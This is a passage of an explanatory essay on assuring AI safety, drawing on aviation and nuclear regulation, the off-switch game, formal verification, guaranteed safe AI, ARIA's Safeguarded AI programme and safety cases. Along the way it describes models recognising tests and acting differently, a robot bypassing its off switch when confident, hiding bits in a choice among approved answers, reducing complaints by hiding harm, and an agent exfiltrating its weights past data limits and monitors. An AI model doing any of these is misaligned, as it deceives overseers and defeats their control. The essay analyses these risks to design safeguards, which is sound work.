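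Controlled development reduces the number of faults engineers introduce. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot. The engineers define the system's environment and task, look for everything that could cause harm, and turn each hazard into a safety requirement. They check that the requirements cover the hazards, design the system, and verify that it meets the requirements. Finally, they present the evidence in an assurance case, the type of document from which AI safety cases developed. They often find new hazards along the way and have to return to an earlier step. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers can verify a system mathematically only if they designed it for this, and can analyse its reliability only if few of its parts interact.

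Good development also makes testing more informative. A companion report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), explains that if testers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* is about even. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that the design contains no faults, the same test makes it likely that the system will run for another 10*n* hours without failing. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without failure would be enough to begin flying. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next, when more aircraft are flying.

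This method exposes the earliest passengers to the most uncertainty, and it works only if the future resembles the past. It also depends on an organised response when something goes wrong. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of the type. The nuclear industry also studies near misses. Siu and colleagues describe a programme, mandated by Congress, in which the NRC ranks events at American plants by how close they came to core damage. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, analysts added detailed fire scenarios to their risk models.

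### Challenger

These methods have failed too. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

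Feynman also criticised how NASA interpreted damage to the rubber rings in the booster joints. On one flight, hot gas burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through. Engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack means they have misunderstood something.

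Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two sealing rings, the second as a backup for the first. In 1982 NASA concluded that the second ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint, and stopped classifying the joint as redundant. The following year it waived its rule requiring a backup and continued to fly. Cold had stiffened both rings by the morning of Challenger's last launch.

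The main safeguard that failed was the ban on single points of failure. NASA knew that the booster joint did not comply, but it also ran the programme, set the launch schedule and decided when to waive the rule. An outside regulator might not have understood the joint any better, but it would have had less reason to grant the waiver.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners had an outside regulator when two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

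The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this. However, it did not apply because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In the actual emergencies, the crews also faced several alarms at once, and they lost control. MCAS worked as specified, and Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all recent failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in the requirements, and none to software that failed to meet them.

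The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some FAA officials who reviewed the aircraft did not know. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

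The response to the first crash failed as well. The FAA estimated that without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. It returned to service in the United States in late 2020, with software that compares both sensors.

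Congress responded with a law that tightened certification. In its 2024 guidance implementing part of the law, the FAA emphasises that manufacturers must clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond.

AI regulators will be even more tempted to delegate safety assessments to the companies they oversee. The FAA has worked with aircraft makers for decades and still relies on their employees, because those employees know the designs best. The EU's AI evaluation unit is much smaller and has far less experience. If such a unit lets a developer classify its own model's dangers, one optimistic classification could exempt the model from the strictest checks, as happened with MCAS.

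### How far the comparison fits AI

Engineers have no accepted theory of how AI models fail. They can calculate how a crack grows in metal, but they cannot yet predict from a model's weights which requests will make it behave dangerously. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this opacity rules out the detailed understanding that strong assurance needs. They propose putting simpler, well-understood systems around the model to check and restrict what it does, though they accept that some of these systems would themselves need AI, for instance to recognise a pedestrian.

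AI models also have no fixed use. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately, because whether a program is safe depends on what it controls. A general-purpose model may draft letters for one customer and run a chemical laboratory for another, and its developer can't list the hazards of uses that nobody has thought of yet. A government could approve a model for particular uses, as it does with medicines, although doctors regularly prescribe medicines for unapproved uses. It could also test for a few behaviours that would be unacceptable in any use, which is the idea behind Russell's red lines.

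A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A bridge carries a test load in the same way as it carries traffic, but Volkswagen's diesel software detected emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 1% would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so testers would need a hundred times as many tests, and they would not know which ones the model had failed to recognise. If it recognised every test, running more of them would not provide that evidence.

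AI developers replace their models within months, whereas Boeing has sold versions of the 737 since the 1960s. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it identifies which parts the change affects and reuses the rest of the old safety analysis. Further training can alter every weight in a model, and nobody can say with confidence which old test results still apply. This makes it harder for AI developers to build on earlier safety evidence as aircraft manufacturers do.

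But a popular model gathers experience much faster than an aircraft. If a model has a billion conversations a day and none goes wrong in a particular way for three days, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one conversation in a billion. This is useful for failures that occur at random and that somebody would notice. It offers little reassurance about a terrorist who spends months looking for the one request that works, or about a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

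Reactors have had very few serious accidents, so analysts also learn from less serious events and from models of how several could combine. A shortage of accidents therefore does not rule out similar analysis for AI, which has already produced near misses, including the Hugging Face break-in. But reactor analysts have diagrams showing which further pumps or valves would have had to fail before a near miss became a disaster. AI has no comparable diagram that experts accept, although Barrett and Baum's fault tree shows the form that one might take.

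These differences make medicine a better comparison for today's AI than aviation. Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they work, and regulators approve them based on trials. Trials can show that a particular harm affects fewer than about one patient in a thousand, but they cannot support a claim anywhere near one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of 10^-12 per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 340 million years of testing without a failure.

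### Whether the theory has to come first

Supporters of regulation reply that the older industries did not begin with good theories either. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, until metal fatigue tore the cabin open. Fatigue tests on whole aircraft later became standard. Bridge designers knew little about how wind makes a deck oscillate until 1940, when wind shook apart the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened. Wind-tunnel tests of long bridges followed.

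Regulators created some of this knowledge themselves. The one-in-a-billion target came from officials who needed a way to judge Concorde. The American government commissioned the first full calculation of reactor accident risks, which appeared in 1975, about 18 years after the country's first commercial reactor started up. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required drug companies to prove effectiveness in well-controlled studies, which helped make randomised trials routine. A company has little reason to pay for such research if its rivals can sell without it, so an AI approval requirement could similarly create demand for better tests and theory.

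Safety rules can also change after a field matures. The NRC adopted new rules for advanced reactors on 25 March 2026, amid a "wholesale revision" of its regulations the president had ordered, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Using the new rules is voluntary. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must explicitly evaluate risk, but may choose between a full probability calculation and other systematic methods. An AI regulator could likewise start with the evidence developers can produce and ask for more as methods improve.

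History supports that gradual approach better than a ban on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Governments let people fly for decades before anyone set a numerical safety target, and the early accidents taught engineers much of what they now know. For systems that could do irreversible harm, however, a regulator could not wait for accidents. It would have to build the theory from near misses, controlled experiments and weaker models, and no industry has yet reached aviation's standard of safety that way.

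## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those that testers never tried, so it could rule out a failure that has never happened. Engineers already do this for some small programs through formal verification. They write a formal specification, which is a requirement precise enough for a computer to check, and then prove that the program meets it.

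Researchers have proposed three ways to get mathematical guarantees for AI. Russell's approach depends on a machine's objective, Tegmark and Omohundro's on what computer hardware will run, and Dalrymple and colleagues' on predicting the effects of an AI system's actions.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to give people what they want, but which are uncertain about what that is. Such a machine has to learn from how people behave, including when someone reaches for its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

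In the game, a robot has three choices about a possible action. It can act immediately, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and always gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

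The robot gains only because the human's decision tells it something. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2 and the robot would do better to act. Now suppose she decides on the merits but makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 1/3. A robot that expects more mistakes than that will bypass the switch, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch.

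People usually take more care when more is at stake, so the paper also considers a human who allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. At *β* = 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers. At *β* = 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, so the robot acts without waiting.

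The robot's confidence causes more trouble than human error. The payoffs in the table are still +10 and −20, but the probability the robot assigns to the bad outcome varies.

| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Human error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 2% | 9.4 | about 4% |
| 0.2% | 9.94 | about 0.4% |

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has little reason to obey them. This does no harm if the machine has learned correctly, but if it is confident and wrong, the off switch fails when people need it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data is often not enough to determine what someone wants. A person who always takes the stairs might enjoy exercise or fear lifts, and a machine that had ruled out the correct explanation from the start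 would never find its mistake.

Later papers relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and human mistakes as unrealistic, so it works out the robot's choice for any pattern of the two. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers the case where the players cannot see the whole situation.

All this analysis assumes a machine that already aims to serve people while remaining unsure what they want. Nobody can confirm that a model trained by today's methods has that aim, so the off-switch game gives developers a goal but no guarantee about any system they have built.

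### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal does not require anyone to know an AI system's goals. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. People first write a formal specification, perhaps with AI assistance. An AI system then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The hardware checks the proof before running the program and does not run anything whose proof is missing or wrong.

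Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the program, because a false proof fails the check. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of about 300 lines of Python that can verify any proof written in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The checker is short enough for people to inspect line by line.

Provable contracts extend the idea from software to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a drone, a DNA synthesiser or a chip factory would check that an action complies with a specification before the device carries it out. "Meta-contracts" would control changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. If the law made manufacturers install these checks, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones in the bioterrorism scenario would each require a proof of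 safety, and the attackers would have to get past all four.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI partly because the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer system cannot be proved safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find it.

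The theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that anyone can find it. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and a true claim about even a small program could need a proof too long to write down. A system without a known proof is therefore not necessarily flawed. Omohundro's practical version of the argument is stronger: complex systems are rarely safe by accident, and attackers keep finding holes in unverified software.

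#### Neural networks

Large neural networks are a serious obstacle to mathematical guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of these proposals, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model's weights are completely intractable to reason about.

Tegmark and Omohundro's first answer is to let a neural network learn a task and then replace it with ordinary software that does the same thing. Another AI system might extract the method from the network, or the network might write the program itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has extracted a readable program that can do what a large language model does. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that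 an AI able to explain all its knowledge as code might already be an AGI, and by then it could be too late.

Omohundro has since placed more emphasis on a second answer, which restricts the network's actions but not its computations. The network must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This avoids having to prove anything about the network itself. The hard parts are then writing the specification and predicting what an action will do.

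#### Attacks on the hardware

A proof about software assumes that the computer runs the software as written. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In a "Rowhammer" attack, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that electrical interference changes the data in the next row. The program doesn't violate the specification, which assumes that reading memory never changes the data.

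Tegmark and Omohundro propose filling devices with sensors that detect heat, radiation, movement and other signs of tampering. A device that detected an attack would erase its cryptographic keys, making it useless to the attacker. They admit that this creates a new weakness, since someone who cannot take over a device could still disable it by setting off the sensors. Ideally, the makers would prove that a device detects every physically possible attack, but Tegmark and Omohundro list this as an unsolved problem.

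Even a sound proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the engineer Andrew Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that it is the machine in the proof, with no hidden circuit or faulty part. This is even harder to check for someone using a chatbot over the internet. Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that people would still have to trust the hardware that produces the signatures. Somebody would need to inspect chip factories and deliveries, so part of the guarantee would depend on honest inspectors.

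### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For an AI system that manages a power grid, the world model might contain equations for the flow of electricity and a range for how much customers will use. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million per day. If the AI proposed shutting down a power station, the verifier would calculate the risk of a blackout and allow the plan only if that risk stayed below the limit.

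Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Judgements by a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated models of cause and effect, compared with scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
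| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | Formal rules for a few simple properties | Random variations on standard tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics without error | Formal rules in which neural networks recognise some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules that people have fully checked | A search that also looks inside the system |
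| 6 | | Formal rules for broad safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Frontier developers mostly use verifiers at the lower levels, whereas according to the paper, strong guarantees require level 8 or above. A single system can mix levels. For example, engineers might hold a sensor to level 5 but would have to accept a much rougher model of how people behave. The weakest part can undermine the rest, since even a level 10 proof is weak evidence of what will really happen if it relies on a poor world model.

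The framework could also let developers keep most of their safety work when they replace an AI system. Once engineers had built a good world model and specification for a power grid, they could put a new AI system behind the same gatekeeper.

### When the world model is wrong

Dickson's main objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the software of NASA's Perseverance lander fail, but they proved nothing about Mars itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounted for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

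Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

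Proponents reply that a model can be correct without being exact. A statement that a room will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the precise temperature. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", meaning it allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. She suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies and would pass a virus that destroyed crops, but it needs far less computing than simulating a body.

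Omohundro's solution is simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. Engineers could prove that the machine follows the list even if they knew no biology. The scientists on the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would not protect against their mistakes. But the gatekeeper would stop a terrorist or an AI system from making anything the board had not approved.

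A similar problem arises when a program interacts with other software. In the comments on Dickson's article *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader asked how anybody could prove that a program will not trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Even if each message the program sent looked harmless, the proof would need a model of every system the program could reach, including bugs that nobody has discovered. Omohundro replied that people should design infrastructure whose safety they can verify. That would protect new systems, but most of the world's software is old, and replacing it would take years.

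Dalrymple and colleagues show how small errors in a world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. Guarantees are therefore much stronger over short periods.

Engineers can make short-term guarantees useful by adding a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that, after the AI's next few actions, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A self-driving car, for example, would always keep enough room to brake. Monitors would also compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if the two diverged. One critic of Ammann's reply objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but every guarantee here depends on assumptions,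 and a monitor can warn people when one no longer holds. Monitoring works only if the warning comes before the damage, so it suits a power grid better than the release of a virus.

### Writing down what counts as harm

A specification can also leave out something important. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the returned items be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Programmers know to add that no item may disappear, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions for "do not harm people".

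Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. The developer could require instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might work until an AI system started optimising for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The system could then reduce complaints by hiding the harm.

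Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots. She writes that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Engineers there can name the states a system must never enter without defining harm in general. Proponents of the framework also expect AI systems to help find cases where a draft specification allows something its writers did not intend.

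A critic who attended the workshop where the framework took shape complained in a comment under Ammann's reply that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they defend its feasibility, and about powerful general AI when they explain its importance. Another asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. These complaints are fair, because the most capable models write, persuade and give advice, and a gatekeeper on the power grid would not restrict those activities. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could still protect the systems through which an AI would do the most damage.

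A powerful AI system might also hide a message in an approved answer. If 1,024 different answers all met the specification, its choice among them could carry 10 bits of information, since 2^10 = 1,024. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one answer is acceptable, so the system could only give that answer or decline. This might work for a mathematical problem, but there is rarely only one acceptable plan for running a factory or treating a patient.

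### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

For many years the main obstacle to verified software was the labour of writing proofs. The standard benchmark is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the computer's memory and processor. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that its code, about 8,700 lines in the programming language C, met its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The original proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly.

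A later programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter. Professional hackers tried to break in, and Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the verified components withstood sustained attacks. This is much better evidence than a proof alone, because the hackers could look for weaknesses that the specification had missed.

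AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing formal proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system could prove 56.5% of a set of theorems from the Metamath library, and that a system from Meta reached 82.6% two years later. By late 2026, AI systems were settling research problems that had been open for decades, with proofs that a computer could check.

Progress on software has been fast too, though from a lower base. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The best model wrote a correct program 61% of the time and a good specification 51% of the time with one attempt per task, but a successful proof only 3.6% of the time. A few months later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), on which Tegmark also worked, supplied more than 12,000 specifications and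 asked models for verified programs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in a system for the programming language Rust, and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

These tasks are far smaller than seL4. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger project in which AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later tested the new program with many malformed files. The tests found no flaws in the verified code, but they revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and another flaw in an unverified part of the library.

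The zlib theorem also shows why the choice of what to prove matters. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, because the theorem does not require the compressed version to be smaller. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns that an AI tool may give a mathematician a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. A computer can confirm that the proof is valid, but someone still has to notice that it proves the wrong statement.

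Faster provers also face theoretical limits. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method efficiently solves every case of an NP-complete problem. Engineers can partly avoid this limit by designing systems that are easy to verify, since they don't need a method that works on every program. They cannot design people, diseases or the economy to be easy to verify, so faster provers help much more with software than with world models.

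Formal verification could still greatly benefit software. Ammann points out that an AI tool for finding bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only defenders. A hospital could use verified software even if no frontier developer accepted any limits on its models. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such software but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it cannot replace other work on AI safety, and that restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive.

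### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious research, supports it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, initially led the programme, which began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped that a demonstration would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to areas such as energy and medical supply chains. ARIA planned to give a single non-profit organisation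 £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to train the AI systems.

In November 2025 the agency announced a change of plan in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. General-purpose AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so training specialised systems no longer seemed the best use of the money. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as the main area for demonstrations. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

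ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason for the change. The original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, an assumption the agency now considers false. A gatekeeper can restrict a model that people reach only through a company's service, but it cannot restrict a downloaded copy running at home unless the hardware enforces the rules.

Ammann set out the new plan in a May 2026 thesis, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under the plan, the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, with AI agents producing verified software and hardware quickly enough to protect important systems from attack. ARIA invited teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical components they could, and invited others to attack the results. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust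 will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the money pays for tools that help people write and check them.

ARIA cancelled the work on a general gatekeeper before anyone could establish whether it was technically feasible. The programme's leaders had concluded that the world was unlikely to adopt gatekeepers in time. They now expect to do more good by protecting computers and infrastructure from powerful AI than by trying to ensure that every powerful AI comes with a guarantee.

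## Guarantees short of proof: safety cases, risk limits and capability limits

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will stay within safe limits, but companies sell these models. A government that wants more than developers' promises could demand a safety case, set a limit on risk, or temporarily stop developers from building more capable systems.

| | What it means | Who writes it | Who could reject it |
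|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in one use for a limited time | The developer | A regulator, auditor or industry committee |
| Risk threshold | A probability of harm that a developer may not exceed | A regulator sets the number, and the developer estimates the risk | The regulator |
| Capability limit | An agreement not to build systems past a stated level yet | Developers or governments | Whoever decides when the limit may be lifted |

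Respecting a capability limit commits developers only to waiting before they build stronger systems, not to claiming that their existing ones are safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. The claim is that a particular event will not happen in a particular use over a set period. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what must be true for that reasoning to hold. A sceptic can find the weakest step more easily when these parts are set out separately.

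*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method, which is used in six British industries, to AI. In this version, a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%. When the period ends, the developer has to make the case again.

The developer first describes everything it wants to run, including the models, the software around them and the staff who review their output. It then replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about users and security. It then examines each part separately, and finally considers what the parts could do together. This last step would have mattered before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had assumed its 1,200 agents could not communicate.

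Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they call inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the system could not cause a disaster even if nobody restricted it. A red team works out how someone might cause the disaster, then designs easier tasks that anyone following those plans would have to manage. Engineers train the model on these tasks. If it still fails them, it probably cannot cause the disaster. The argument's weak point is that the red team has to be about as inventive as all the model's users. The test results may also understate what the model can do if someone later writes better software around it.

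In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the disaster but argues that it could not get past the safeguards. Reviewers assume that the model, or a user, will try the best available plan, and a red team plays the attacker. This argument also depends on the red team's imagination and on the safeguards working outside the test.

A trustworthiness argument claims that a system capable of getting past safeguards and causing a disaster would not do so, because it reliably behaves as intended. But the system may encounter situations in use that never came up in testing. Suppose one conversation in 10 million triggers dangerous behaviour. A million test conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, but a model that has a billion conversations a day would have about a hundred of them every day. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers will need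 fundamental research advances before they can make this argument convincingly for advanced systems.

In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgment that the system is safe. The developer must first show that the advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts, so it needs a trustworthiness argument for them. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments towards deference arguments as systems become more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three.

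The Hugging Face break-in has already made it hard to argue that the strongest models are unable to hack, so their developers have to rely on control or trust for this danger.

### An example for one hazard

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software and wants to show that the agent will not copy itself onto outside computers. The company claims that the chance of such a copy in the next 90 days is below 1 in 1,000. The model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the servers that hold them can send out only 5 gigabytes a day, so a full copy would take 200 days to send. As evidence, the company provides a record of the limit working and a report from a red team that tried to get around it.

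This is a control argument. It works whatever the agent's goals are, but it fails if an assumption is wrong. An agent that could compress its weights to a quarter of their size without losing much ability would need only 50 days. It might also find a connection that the engineers had overlooked, as OpenAI's agents did.

The company also has to attach a probability to the claim. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the agent tries to leave, a 2% chance that the limit on outgoing data fails, and a 5% chance that a separate monitor misses the attempt. If these are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000, which is well below the claimed risk limit. But the 10% comes from tests that the agent may have recognised as tests. A careful reviewer would assume that the agent will try, which raises the risk to 1 in 1,000, no longer below the claimed risk limit. If whatever defeats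 the limit on outgoing data also disables the monitor, the risk rises to 1 in 50.

### What developers have published

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published an inability case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation, and concluded that the models of the time were not good enough at either to do serious harm by scheming.

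In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work in ways that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning. In August 2026 Anthropic released a redacted risk report, which Amodei (2026) cites in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as part of the company's effort to inform the public.

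In each case a developer wrote about its own models. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument but could not keep a model off the market. Redactions may protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but readers then have to trust evidence they cannot see. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that the risk case and safety case resemble a prosecution and a defence. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

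### Setting a risk threshold

A safety case needs a definition of acceptable risk, and developers have an interest in a lenient one. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set the risk limits. A developer would have to show that a high-risk system's risks are below those limits before building or releasing it. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to wait.

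One way to choose a threshold is to start from the harm that society will tolerate. If people accept an average of *a* deaths a year from some danger, a disaster would kill *h* people, and *n* developers could each cause one, then each developer's yearly probability should be no more than

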